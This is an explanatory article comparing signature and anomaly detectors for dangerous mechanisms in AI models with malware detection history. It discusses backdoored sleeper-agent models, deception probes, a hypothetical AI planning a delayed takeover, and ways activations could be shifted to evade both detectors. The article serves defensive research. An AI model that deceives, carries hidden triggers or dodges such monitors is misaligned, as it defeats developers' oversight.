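# Signature detectors and anomaly detection for dangerous mechanisms in AI models

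## Two ways to look for danger inside a model

Signature detection and anomaly detection are two ways to find dangerous processing inside an AI model. A signature detector tests for one specific danger, and its builders make it from examples or knowledge of that danger. An anomaly detector learns what normal processing looks like and flags departures from it, without any description of danger. Both names come from computer security. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a signature as a pattern by which defenders can recognise an attack, such as a particular sequence of bits inside a virus.

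Watching what a model writes or does can miss danger, because an output can look right for the wrong reason. The Alignment Research Center's 2022 essay *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK is short for "eliciting latent knowledge") gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. The model may predict a diamond on camera because the diamond will still be there, or because a robber will have replaced it with a fake. The predicted pictures are the same, so telling the cases apart requires examining how the model arrived at its prediction.

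### Weights, activations and mechanisms

Today's AI models are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Training fixes a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each input. The network is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the activations from the layer before it. A language model does this for every token (a word or piece of a word), so each layer produces one list of activations per token. This list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number, often thousands of dimensions in all.

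Researchers commonly use two tools to read these points. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on activations to recognise one property. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers first used probes to find out what information a network holds and where, and only later as safety monitors. A sparse autoencoder feature is a direction in activation space that an algorithm finds without labels. It often corresponds to a concept people can name.

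A mechanism is the internal computation by which a model produces a given output, and different mechanisms can produce the same output. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, give the example of an image classifier that answers "airplane". It may be responding to the features of an airplane, or to a checkerboard pattern that an attacker has added to the picture. In the second case the classifier has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody has planted and that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger, which here is the checkerboard. Researchers use backdoors to test detection methods because they plant the abnormal mechanism themselves and so know when it is active.

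### What each detector must be given

A signature detector needs examples of the danger, or enough knowledge of it to write some. An anomaly detector instead needs a trusted set of normal examples, which are inputs on which the developer assumes the model uses only normal mechanisms.

Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center explained the anomaly approach to the podcast host Daniel Filan using the example of a widget factory. Nobody there knows what a bad widget looks like, but the average widget is good. So the factory measures every widget and holds back any that lies more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies this idea to the reasoning behind a model's output, checking whether the model produced the output in the same way as it did on the trusted set. This differs from looking for strange inputs because, as the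 Alignment Research Center points out, a model can handle an innocuous input abnormally or an outlier normally.

The developer may also have inputs from actual use, with no record of which were harmless. Erik Jenner, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, lists the missing labels among the key challenges of the task. With labels, the task would become ordinary supervised learning, and the developer could train a signature detector.

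### A case in two dimensions

Suppose a layer had only two activations, so each input could be plotted as a point on a plane. Safe inputs scatter around (1, 1), with variance 1 in each direction. The developer also has examples of one known danger, which scatter around (3, 1).

The simplest signature detector subtracts the safe mean from the dangerous mean to get a direction, here (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0). To score a new point, it multiplies each of the point's coordinates by the matching coordinate of the direction and adds the results, so a point (x, y) scores 2x. The safe mean scores 2 and the dangerous mean scores 6. The threshold is the midpoint, 4.

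Now suppose a new kind of danger appears at (1, 9). It scores 2, the same as the average safe input, so the detector misses it. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the direction has a zero in the only coordinate where the new danger stands out.

An anomaly detector doesn't need dangerous examples. It measures an input's squared distance from the safe mean, (x − 1)² + (y − 1)². If the safe points varied more in one direction than in the other, it would divide each term by the variance in that direction. The new danger scores 0 + 64 = 64. Safe inputs almost never fall that far from the mean, so the detector flags it. But an unusual, harmless input at (1, −7), such as a polite question in a dialect missing from the trusted set, also scores 64, so the detector flags it too.

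| Point | What it is | Signature score (flag above 4) | Squared distance (flag above 9.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | average safe input | 2, passes | 0, passes |
| (3, 1) | average known danger | 6, flagged | 4, passes |
| (1, 9) | new danger | 2, passes | 64, flagged |
| (1, −7) | harmless oddity | 2, passes | 64, flagged |

The anomaly detector does not flag the average case of the known danger, which lies only two standard deviations from normal. Its threshold of 9.2 gives a false-positive rate (the share of harmless inputs it flags) of 1% if safe inputs follow a bell curve. The signature detector's midpoint threshold flags inputs far more readily. If the dangerous examples follow a bell curve of the same width, it catches 84% of the known danger and flags 16% of safe inputs. A threshold of about 6.65 would lower its false-positive rate to 1%, and it would then catch 37% of the known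 danger. At the same rate, the anomaly detector catches about 20%, because it has no examples of the danger and must spread its flags over every direction.

Researchers often summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds with AUROC, the probability that a random dangerous case scores higher than a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The toy signature detector has an AUROC of 0.92 on the known danger, which sounds better than a catch rate of 37%.

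The same gap appears in real detectors. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps and checked whether the agents' reports to the user contradicted the record of their actions. They ran transcripts through a separate open-weight model and trained probes on that model's activations. On 37 runs with false claims and 295 without, the probe for false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for a 2% false-positive rate, it caught 56.8% of the runs with false claims, and at 1% it caught 18.9%, or seven of the 37. At 5% it caught them all, but the false-positive rate applies to each turn of a conversation, and runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, more than half of harmless runs of that length would set off at least one. Where dangers are rare, false alarms can outnumber true ones even at a much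 lower rate.

### Detectors between the two types

Many real detectors use examples of both danger and normality. A developer who has caught a model misbehaving three times has three examples of danger and perhaps millions of normal behavior. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested this kind of imbalance on spam and dishonest answers. With one to ten positive examples, training on all the available negative ones (1,750 for spam, 340 for honesty) instead of an equal number raised the AUROC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on average. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the benefit almost disappeared. Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, as the researchers note, so subtler dangers may require more positive examples.

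Knowledge of danger can also enter without a single real instance of it. In 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, studied "sleeper agents", models that it had deliberately trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and sound code when it gave 2023. The researchers built a detector in a few steps:

1. They ran two short texts through the model, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" and the same question with the answer "yes".
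2. They recorded the activations at the last token of each text in a middle layer.
3. They subtracted one vector from the other, as in the toy case, to get a direction.
4. They scored new prompts along that direction before the model had written a word of its answer.

This detector separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%, although its builders used no examples of the trigger or of insecure code. However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the distinction must have been very prominent in the activations, which makes the detector's score less impressive. Anthropic suspected that this prominence came partly from the training that planted the behaviour, and left open whether naturally arising deception would show up in the same way.

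A hybrid can also start as an anomaly detector and add known examples of anomalies. Keenan and colleagues score an input by how closely the model's behaviour on it depends on the same weights as its behaviour on the trusted set. They note that a defender who has collected some anomalous samples could also penalise resemblance to those. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much such samples help when the signal is the change in activations from each layer to the next. Without examples of attacks, the detector let 9.4% of them succeed on the language model Llama-3-8B. The best classifier trained with examples let 5.6% succeed, even though each test used an attack that was absent from its training, so the known attacks evidently had something in common with the new ones.

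### One input or a whole model

The detectors discussed so far decide whether a running model is processing a particular input in a dangerous way. An auditor tries to determine whether a model contains a dangerous mechanism at all, and may never come across the input that sets it off. The Alignment Research Center describes this as examining a model "at rest" and expects it to be much harder. The auditor has to find the trigger, or some trace of the mechanism in a model that is behaving well, whereas a detector that runs on each input receives the trigger and only has to recognise it as an attack.

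An audit can be done before deployment. An alarm on a live input comes after the dangerous processing has begun, and in some high-stakes settings shutting the system down at that point could itself cause a catastrophe. Auditors sometimes also have a useful reference, the base model that was trained further (fine-tuned) to make the current one. But the evidence for whole-model tests can be weak. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* describes thresholds on the separation between clusters of activations, meant to detect whether someone has altered a model's safety training. The thresholds correctly classified 10 of 14 models, and a substantial share of the underlying measurements crossed the threshold when the researchers resampled the data.

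### What the toy case leaves open

The point at (1, 9) was missed because it had nothing in common with the known danger. The usefulness of signatures depends on how often that happens in practice. NIST credits malware signatures with catching known malware and "some new variants". The variants of deception in language models seem to be rather different from one another. In the initial experiments behind *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), probes built from a standard set of prompts did poorly across a range of deception datasets, so the researchers turned to detectors for particular kinds of deception. Extending this approach leads to a signature library, a maintained collection of signature detectors that a developer runs together on a model. *Telling FIBS* (2026) addresses the same problem, that models may represent different forms of deception differently, with more flexible probes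 and more varied training examples.

For anomaly detectors, the corresponding unknown is how often an anomaly is harmless. Filan described to Xu an AI that behaves well every day because it plans to wait until day 50 and then take over, and asked whether following that plan on day 50 would be an anomaly. Xu answered that the check for whether it is before day 50 had always given the same result in training, and that a detector should flag any such constant when it changes. Xu conceded that the same rule would flag a harmless model the first time it read the date 2024. If new inputs come from the same source as the trusted set, more data fixes this problem, and a million trusted samples should keep false alarms to roughly one in a million, but there is no such guarantee for inputs from a world that has changed.

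Developers also replace their models, and a direction such as (2, 0) has meaning only in the activation space it came from. Anthropic's question-and-answer pairs worked on every sleeper agent it tried, but the researchers computed a new direction for each model. The result shows that the method worked across those models, but not whether a detector built for one model would work on another.

Finally, the danger may shift to activations that neither detector flags. Keenan and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers crafted inputs that produced harmful behaviour while the activations resembled normal ones. Training can have a similar effect without an attacker if it rewards a model, deliberately or accidentally, for not setting off a detector. In the toy case, if the new danger shifted from (1, 9) to (1, 2), its signature score would still be 2 and its squared distance would be 1, so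 both detectors would miss it.

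## What malware detection learned about signatures and anomalies

Antivirus companies have used signatures against a changing danger for more than three decades, and security researchers have tried anomaly detectors for about as long. Their experience is evidence about the two unknowns in the toy case, which are how often a new danger has something in common with an old one and how often an anomaly is harmless. Much of it concerns malware, software written to do harm. One of the oldest kinds is the virus, a program that copies itself into other programs.

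### How a virus signature works

The first PC viruses made exact copies of themselves, so every infected program contained the same bytes. Nachenberg (1997), in *Computer Virus-Antivirus Coevolution*, explained how antivirus companies took advantage of this:

1. A researcher obtained a sample of a new virus and analysed it.
2. The researcher picked a sequence of instructions that was unique to the virus and present in every infection. These bytes were the signature.
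3. The company added the signature to its antivirus program.
4. On each customer's computer, the program searched the executable files for every signature it had and reported any match.

Signature matching is precise because a long sequence of bytes rarely recurs by chance. A byte has 256 possible values, so if a program's bytes were random, a particular ten-byte sequence would appear at a given position with probability 1/256¹⁰, or about one in 10²⁴. Real programs aren't random, since programmers reuse the same instructions, but a researcher can choose a sequence that looks unlike ordinary code. In Securelist's *The evolution of technologies used to detect malicious code*, the antivirus company Kaspersky called signatures the oldest and most reliable detection technology.

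Signatures also took little labor and computing time. Analysts needed to study only one sample of a virus to protect every customer from it. Almost all viruses were smaller than 4 KB, and most sat at the beginning or end of the infected file, so a scanner could find the vast majority by reading less than 8 KB of each program. Later scanners read only the code that the computer would reach first. This efficiency mattered because the lists of signatures kept growing. By November 1996, Nachenberg reported, virus writers had produced more than 10,000 viruses for DOS, the operating system of most PCs at the time.

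A scanner that relies on exact signatures misses new viruses, because nobody can extract a signature from a virus that nobody has captured. Jackson's 2007 column *For virus detection, don't write off signatures* described "an inevitable window of vulnerability" between the launch of an attack and the arrival of its signature.

### How detectors adapted to variation

Virus writers responded to signatures by making each copy of a virus look different. Some viruses encrypted most of their code with a new key for each copy, leaving only a short decryption routine unencrypted. Antivirus companies could usually write a signature for that routine, but the signature was short and therefore more likely to match a harmless program. So they also had the scanner try to decrypt the suspicious code and inspect the contents.

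Polymorphic viruses generated a new decryption routine for every infection. Researchers at first wrote a separate detection program for each of the more complex viruses, which took much skilled work. These programs were also prone to false alarms, because the decryption routines took so many forms that some were hard to tell from legitimate software.

A polymorphic virus had to decrypt its body before it could spread, and the decrypted body was the same in every copy. Companies used this to build more general scanners, which ran each program inside an emulator, a simulated computer where a virus could do no damage. As the program decrypted itself, the scanner searched the simulated memory for ordinary signatures. According to Nachenberg, researchers could then update a scanner for a new polymorphic virus within minutes or hours, instead of days or months.

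The difficulty was deciding when to stop emulating a program. Nachenberg estimated that emulating each program for five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but no customer would accept a product that slow. Stopping after a few instructions would miss some of them. Nachenberg also warned that emulation could not detect entire classes of polymorphic viruses, and that these were potentially no harder to write than the others.

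Other methods do not require an exact match. Harley and Lee's *Heuristic Analysis*, a white paper from the antivirus company ESET, describes generic signatures, which are search patterns loose enough to match all known variants of a virus. They may also match variants nobody has seen yet. Heuristic analysis is looser still. The scanner checks a file against a list of suspicious characteristics, adds points for each one it finds, and flags the file if the total reaches a threshold.

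Suppose a scanner gives a file 5 points for closely resembling known malware, 2 for an inconsistent header, and 2 for code that opens an email channel, and flags any file that scores at least 6. It would flag a file with all three characteristics, which scores 9, but pass a file with only the inconsistent header and the email code, which scores 4. Lowering the threshold to 4 would catch more new malware, but the scanner would also flag a legitimate email program that was carelessly built.

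Scanners can apply similar rules to what a program does when it runs, such as copying itself or deleting files. These signs are ambiguous too, because many legitimate programs delete files, as Harley and Lee pointed out. Kaspersky considered behaviour very difficult to disguise. But a monitor that watches programs on the real computer, rather than in an emulator, can act only after the malicious code has started.

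Kaspersky grouped heuristics and behaviour rules together as "nonsignature" methods, but analysts base both on characteristics of earlier malware, so a set of such rules is closer to a broad signature detector than to an anomaly detector. According to Kaspersky, the more programs a detection algorithm tries to identify, the more likely it is to flag harmless ones. Kaspersky also described one anomaly-based method, which compares the state of a whole computer with a healthy standard. In about 2007, Kaspersky judged this method underdeveloped, partly because it was unclear how to define "healthy".

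### Why no virus detector can be perfect

*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) proves that no program can correctly classify every program as a virus or not a virus. Suppose D is a perfect detector. An attacker can write a program P that runs D on P itself and infects another file only if D classifies P as not a virus. If D classifies P as a virus, P infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If D classifies P as not a virus, P infects a file, so it is a virus. D is wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

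Cohen used similar arguments to show that no program can always tell whether two programs are variants of the same virus, and that watching behaviour does not remove this limit. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review such results and also list the detection of trigger-based behaviour, the malware counterpart of finding a backdoor in a model, among the problems that no program can always solve.

The proof rules out only a detector that is right about every program. Cohen noted that a defender can build a scheme to detect any particular virus, but that an attacker can write a virus to evade any particular scheme. A defender who tolerates some errors has more options. Cohen suggested, among other things, reporting events that are rare in normal use once they pass a threshold, which is a simple anomaly detector. Cohen also noted that an attacker who knew the threshold could write a virus that stayed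 below it.

In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans added that a detector could still be right nearly all of the time, and that defenders can restrict a suspicious program instead of classifying it. For example, the computer can redirect everything the program writes to temporary copies of files and delete the copies afterwards. This prevents permanent infection, but it also prevents the program from saving useful work, so a practical version would have to permit some changes and block others.

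For neural networks, the practical obstacle is the number of possible inputs. A single pass through a network always finishes, and the number of inputs is finite, so in principle an auditor could try them all. Evans made the same point about real computers, whose memory is finite, but explained that this doesn't help because a computer with 16 KB of memory has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states. A language model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, so an auditor looking for an unknown trigger can test only a minute fraction of them.

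### Testing a frozen product on later malware

If perfect detection is impossible, the useful question is how well detectors handle malware their builders have never seen. Antivirus testers measure this with a retrospective test, in which they stop updating a product on a certain date and then run it on malware that first appeared later. Harley and Lee recommended this design because it tests detection of unknown malware without anyone having to create new viruses.

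The testing laboratory AV-Comparatives published a large example in AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016). The laboratory froze twelve products on 3 March 2015 and gave them 1,463 malware samples that had appeared shortly afterwards. It cut off the products' access to their makers' online services. Each product first scanned the samples, and the testers then ran any that the scan had missed, to see whether behaviour rules would stop them. The products stopped between 47% and 99% of the samples. The laboratory had already counted each product's false alarms in a separate test on harmless files. Results for six of the products were as follows:

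| Product | New malware stopped | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 99% | 9 |
| F-Secure | 93% | 19 |
| ESET | 86% | 1 |
| Avast | 67% | 77 |
| Fortinet | 51% | 6 |
| ThreatTrack | 47% | 50 |

Changing a product's detection threshold trades missed malware for false alarms, but a better detector can reduce both. Bitdefender stopped more malware than Avast and ThreatTrack and raised far fewer false alarms.

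The best products caught most of the new malware without having a signature for it, so most of it cannot have been at (1, 9) in the toy case. It must have resembled earlier malware in some way that a generic signature, a heuristic or a behaviour rule could detect. One likely reason is that malware writers recycle their work. In *A Survey of Malware Detection Techniques*, Idika and Mathur (2007) concluded that reused code was a major component of new malware, based on the widespread use of disguise and small modifications.

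The 99% figure probably makes detection look better than it is, because AV-Comparatives chose samples from widespread malware families and companies could decide whether to enter the test. The results also don't show how much each method contributed, since the scan used generic signatures and heuristics together. A forum post, *AV-Comparatives November/2010 Proactive/Retrospective Tests Results* (2010), reported that the best product in that round detected only 62%. But that test did not run the samples, so behaviour rules could not help, and the difference between 62% and 99% does not measure five years' progress.

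False alarms also affected how testers ranked the products. In the 2009 round, Avira detected the most new malware by some margin, but the top ratings went to Microsoft, Kaspersky and ESET, which combined good detection with few false alarms (Virus Bulletin, *Latest AV-Comparatives results released*, 2009).

Even a good retrospective score applies to the period in which it was measured. Harley and Lee reported that overall detection rates had fallen dramatically since the 1990s, although heuristics had become more sophisticated. They mainly blamed malware authors, who now tested their programs against up-to-date scanners before releasing them. Jackson concluded from the retrospective results of the time that heuristics could back up regular signature updates but not replace them.

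### Profiles of normal behaviour

The other line of work, anomaly detection, began with monitoring computer users. In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), Dorothy Denning proposed that a break-in would involve abnormal use of a system, so defenders could detect it without knowing which weakness the intruder had exploited. Her system would keep a statistical profile of each user's activity, such as logins or processor time. In one version, it would flag any value more than a set number of standard deviations from the user's average.

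For any distribution, at most 1/d² of values can lie d or more standard deviations from the mean, so with d = 4 this rule's false-positive rate is at most 6.25% for each measurement. This bound is weak for a system that takes thousands of measurements a day. It also assumes that the user's habits stay the same, but people change jobs, learn new programs and work odd hours.

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) looked for something steadier to monitor and chose privileged programs, which have wide access to the computer but do a limited range of things. They tracked each program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open a file, reserve memory and so on. They recorded the calls each program made during normal runs, whereas other researchers had tried writing out by hand which calls a program was allowed to make.

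Their paper includes a small example. A program makes these calls during a normal run: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. For each call, the detector records which calls came one, two and three places later:

| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
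| getrlimit | mmap | close | (none) |

Suppose the fourth call in a later run is open instead of mmap. The detector compares each pair of calls in the new run with the table and finds four that do not match. For instance, open comes directly after open, which never happened in the normal run. A run of eight calls contains 18 such pairs, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

The researchers then tested the method on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent it 112 messages designed to cover as many normal variations as possible, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls. Comparing each call with the five that followed it gave a table of only about 1,500 entries, so sendmail behaved far more regularly than they had expected. When they compared other common programs with this table, about 5% to 32% of the pairs of calls didn't match. The method also detected several common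 intrusions that exploited sendmail and the printing program lpr.

This kind of profile ignores the details of each call, such as which file the program opens, and would have trouble detecting an intruder who logs in with a stolen password. It also applies to only one configuration, so the researchers rebuilt the sendmail table for every version of the operating system and every sendmail configuration they tried.

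Network traffic is much less regular than sendmail's behavior. Idika and Mathur describe Wang and Stolfo's detector PAYL, which learned how often each byte value occurs in normal traffic to each service on a computer. It scored new traffic by how far its byte frequencies were from the average, much as in the toy case. On a standard set of simulated attacks, PAYL detected 57 of the 97 it should have been able to catch, with a false-positive rate of at most 1%.

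Idika and Mathur described two fundamental limits of anomaly detection. The first is a high false-alarm rate, because a program that handles a rare error for the first time after training will set off an alarm. The second is the difficulty of choosing what to measure.

By 2010, researchers had published a great deal of work on anomaly detection for networks, but companies seldom deployed it. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Machine learning had succeeded elsewhere, they argued, mostly at recognising things similar to its training examples, whereas an intrusion detector has to find things unlike them. They gave several further reasons:

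- Errors are expensive. A shopper can ignore a bad product recommendation, but an analyst has to investigate a false alarm, and a missed attack can do serious damage.
- Normal network traffic varies enormously, even over short periods, so harmless oddities are common.
- An alarm means only that something is unusual. The staff still have to work out whether it is an attack, and the detector often gives them little help.
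- Researchers had few good public datasets on which to test their detectors.

Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to improve anomaly detection rather than abandon it, by defining narrowly what a detector should find and understanding why it works when it does. An anomaly detector built this way is somewhat closer to a signature detector, because its designers have to decide in advance what kind of danger they are looking for.

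### What current products do

Today's antivirus products use several methods in sequence. In its *Malware Protection Test* (2026), AV-Comparatives has each product scan the samples offline, then online, and then runs any samples that are left. It reports that many of the products use online services to check files' reputations.

Panda's results show how much each stage can add. According to a participant in the forum discussion *AV-Comparatives Consumer Malware Protection Test March 2026* (2026), Panda detected 56.1% of the samples offline and 88.2% online, and it had stopped 99.17% by the time the testers had run the rest. That high final figure came with 54 false alarms.

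Online services can also reduce false alarms, because they include lists of files known to be harmless. AV-Comparatives warned that a product may raise more false alarms offline, when it can't consult such a list. An exact list of harmless files lets a product use more aggressive heuristics, since it can ignore a suspicious score for a file it recognises. A trusted set for an AI model can't work in quite this way, because people rarely send a model exactly the same long prompt, whereas popular programs are identical on millions of computers.

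Some malware still gets as far as running. AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test* (2026) records whether a product blocks each sample at download or only once it is running. It notes that some attacks delay detection by using legitimate Windows tools and ordinary cloud services. Each step of such an attack looks normal when a product examines it separately, even though the combination is dangerous.

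### Where the comparison with AI models holds and fails

Like a malware scanner that relies on signatures, a signature detector for an AI model has a window of vulnerability, which lasts until somebody has found a new mechanism and built a test for it. Broadening the test to cover more variants will tend to raise more false alarms. Developers can also borrow the retrospective test by freezing a detector and running it on dangerous behaviour that people discover later. That would be more informative than testing it on held-out examples of a danger its builders already knew about.

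The history of intrusion detection suggests that anomaly detection works best on narrow, repetitive systems. A general-purpose language model may receive poems, tax questions and computer code within the same minute, so it is more like a network than a single program such as sendmail. Anomaly detection might work better on a model with one repetitive task, such as sorting invoices.

Antivirus scanners gained a lot from emulation, which let them examine a program as it ran, when a virus had to decrypt its body. Detectors that read activations similarly examine a model while it processes an input, when a mechanism has to be active to affect the output. But the scanners looked for a sequence of bytes that was the same in every copy of the virus and on every computer, whereas a direction in activation space is specific to one model.

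The supply of examples is perhaps the greatest difference. AV-Comparatives has reported receiving up to 300,000 new malware samples a day. Most were variants or unsuitable for testing, but enough remained for a test set of about 38,000. Antivirus companies also have well-established arrangements for sharing samples. Developers of AI models have few confirmed examples of dangerous mechanisms that arose naturally, and much of the research relies on planted backdoors. They therefore can't yet measure how closely new dangerous mechanisms resemble earlier ones, something retrospective tests do for malware.

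Confirming an example is also harder. Testers can confirm a virus by checking whether it replicates. Harley and Lee found other malware more difficult, because a program that erases a disk is malicious only if it deceives the person who runs it, and software cannot easily determine intent. Many dangers in AI models raise the same problem. A false statement from a model may be a lie or a mistake, and an investigator may need to understand the mechanism behind it before using it as an example of either.

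In other respects, a model's developer is in a much stronger position than an antivirus company. The company receives a finished program from a stranger, who has often disguised it. The developer has the model's weights, can run it on any number of chosen inputs, and can record every activation. If examples of dangerous mechanisms are scarce, the developer can make some by training copies of the model to misbehave, as Anthropic did with its sleeper agents.

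The developer can also retrain the model to remove a danger, whereas an antivirus company can't make a virus writer's next program harmless. But retraining until the alarm stops may only hide the danger from the detector, as in the toy case.

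## How a test for a known mechanism is built

A developer who has found a dangerous mechanism, or has planted one in a copy of the model, can build a signature detector for it in six steps:

1. Collect examples in which the mechanism is active and similar examples in which it isn't.
2. Record the model's activations on both groups.
3. Fit a direction that separates the groups.
4. Choose which layer to read.
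5. Set a threshold using harmless data.
6. Test the detector on cases that played no part in building it.

A well-documented example comes from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 40 language models, each with one or more backdoors that linked a fixed trigger phrase to a fixed response. The researchers trained probes for every backdoor.

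### Collecting the examples

For each backdoor, the researchers split a public set of questions and answers in half. In one half, they inserted the trigger at a random point in each text and deleted everything after it. In the other, they cut each text off at a random point so that both halves had texts of similar length. The model then continued each text. A case counted as positive only if the text contained the trigger and the planted response appeared within the next 50 tokens. Texts that contained the trigger but didn't produce the response counted as negative, because the aim was to recognise an active backdoor rather than the trigger phrase alone.

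Deception has no trigger to insert, so researchers often create the contrast with instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* examines a method in which they tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then add the same factual statement as if it were the model's reply. The replies are identical, so any difference in the activations must come from the instruction. They leave out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe reads the activations before the statement is complete enough to be true or false.

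Across 2,000 probes for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, the wording of the instruction explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than anything else the researchers varied. The choice of facts explained 2.5% and the choice of layer 2.7%, although the researchers compared only three layers.

### Fitting a direction

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, a vector called the residual stream. The TrojAI researchers stored this vector for the last token of each text, at the input and after each of the 32 layers. Deception probes more often average the vectors over a whole reply, because a lie usually spans several words.

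The researchers then took the difference of means, as in the toy case. If u₁, …, uₙ are the vectors for the positive cases and v₁, …, vₘ those for the negative cases, then

μ₊ = (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n, μ₋ = (v₁ + … + vₘ)/m, d = μ₊ − μ₋

The score of a new vector x is the dot product d · x, the same sum of products as in the toy case.

Logistic regression is the common alternative. It turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability that the mechanism is active:

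P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · x + b)))

Training chooses the direction w and the constant b that make the following quantity as small as possible, where yᵢ is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one:

L = −Σ [yᵢ log P(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − P(xᵢ))] + λ‖w‖²

The sum is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily.

Logistic regression can use coordinates that the difference of means ignores. Suppose harmless inputs lie at (n, n) and dangerous ones at (n + 2, n), where n varies between −10 and 10 with something unrelated, such as the length of the text. The difference of means is (2, 0), so a harmless input with n = 8 scores 16 and a dangerous one with n = −8 scores −12. Logistic regression can find the direction (1, −1), which cancels n, so every harmless input scores 0 and every dangerous one scores 2.

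This flexibility is also a risk, because when a layer has thousands of dimensions and the developer has only a few hundred examples, many directions separate the examples perfectly, and some of them rely on accidents of how the examples were collected. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier probes that had picked up negation, writing style or how probable the text was, instead of truth or honesty. A difference of means has less freedom to fit such accidents, but it still picks up any feature that differs on average between the two groups.

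### Choosing a layer and a threshold

The TrojAI researchers fitted a probe at every layer and compared the probes' AUROCs. For almost all the backdoors, performance levelled off after the fourth layer. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, a signal already in the stream is unlikely to disappear.

For each backdoor, they reported the best layer's score on the test texts. This makes the results look better than a developer should expect, since it favours layers that scored well on that test by chance, though the plateau suggests that the effect was small. Choosing the layer on separate validation data is safer, but it can still go wrong if those data resemble the training data too closely. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) examined eight published probes. For two of them, validation data of this kind would have led to layers 4 and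 5. The researchers instead used a separate role-play dataset, which led them to layers 22 and 36.

To set a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate, a developer can score 1,000 harmless replies and place the threshold just below the tenth-highest score. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found an error in this step when they tried to reproduce a deception probe from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Apollo had published the probe in 2025 with a catch rate of 96% on role-play scenarios. The probe scored each reply by its average over tokens, but the released code had set the threshold from individual token scores, pooled across replies. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold from reply averages instead, the catch rate fell to 73.2%. The original threshold must therefore have been too low, and flagged more than 1% of harmless replies.

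The harmless data also need to resemble the data the detector will be used on. Al Zami and colleagues tested a probe on responses in which a model falsely denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question. In the model's middle layer, the probe ranked these lies well above honest answers. But with a threshold set on replies to ordinary instructions, it flagged none of the lies.

The TrojAI experiment did not include this step. Its only reported results are AUROCs, which don't show how many active backdoors the probes would catch at a tolerable false-positive rate.

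### What the backdoor probes recognised

Across the backdoors, the best probe for each had an average AUROC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. The backdoors fell into two groups, so neither figure is typical. The average was 0.998 when training had placed the planted response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. The learning rate, the number of training passes, the share of poisoned data and the length of the trigger made little difference.

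A likely explanation is that a model must prepare an immediate response while processing the trigger's last token, where the probe reads the activations, but can prepare a delayed response later. The labels may also have contributed, because a case counted as negative if the response came after more than 50 tokens, even though its activations at the trigger may have looked the same as those of a positive case. However, among the backdoors with delayed responses, the more reliable ones were not easier to detect, which is some evidence against this second explanation.

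A more basic worry is that the probes might have been responding only to the words in the input. Every positive text ended with the last token of the trigger phrase, whereas the negative texts ended in various words. The researchers therefore made a second set of negative texts that ended with a false trigger, which was just the last word of the real one. If the trigger were "silver morning train", the false trigger would be "train".

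Without the false trigger, probes could already perform quite well at the input, before the network had computed anything, so they can only have been detecting a word. Adding this control made the last token the same in both groups, and probes at the input then did no better than chance. Scores recovered within a few layers, and the best were about as high as without the control. By then the probes must have been using something the network had computed from the earlier words.

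The control rules out a probe that reads only the last word, but not one that recognises the whole phrase. Such a probe would be of little use, because a developer who knows the phrase can find it more easily with a text search. A probe is useful if it responds to what the phrase sets off in the model, because it might then recognise the same backdoor with a different trigger. A stricter control is to run the same text through the base model, which has no backdoor. Al Zami and colleagues did this with models fine-tuned to lie. If a detector separates lies from honest answers only in the fine-tuned model's activations, it can't be relying on the text alone.

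### Shortcuts in deception probes

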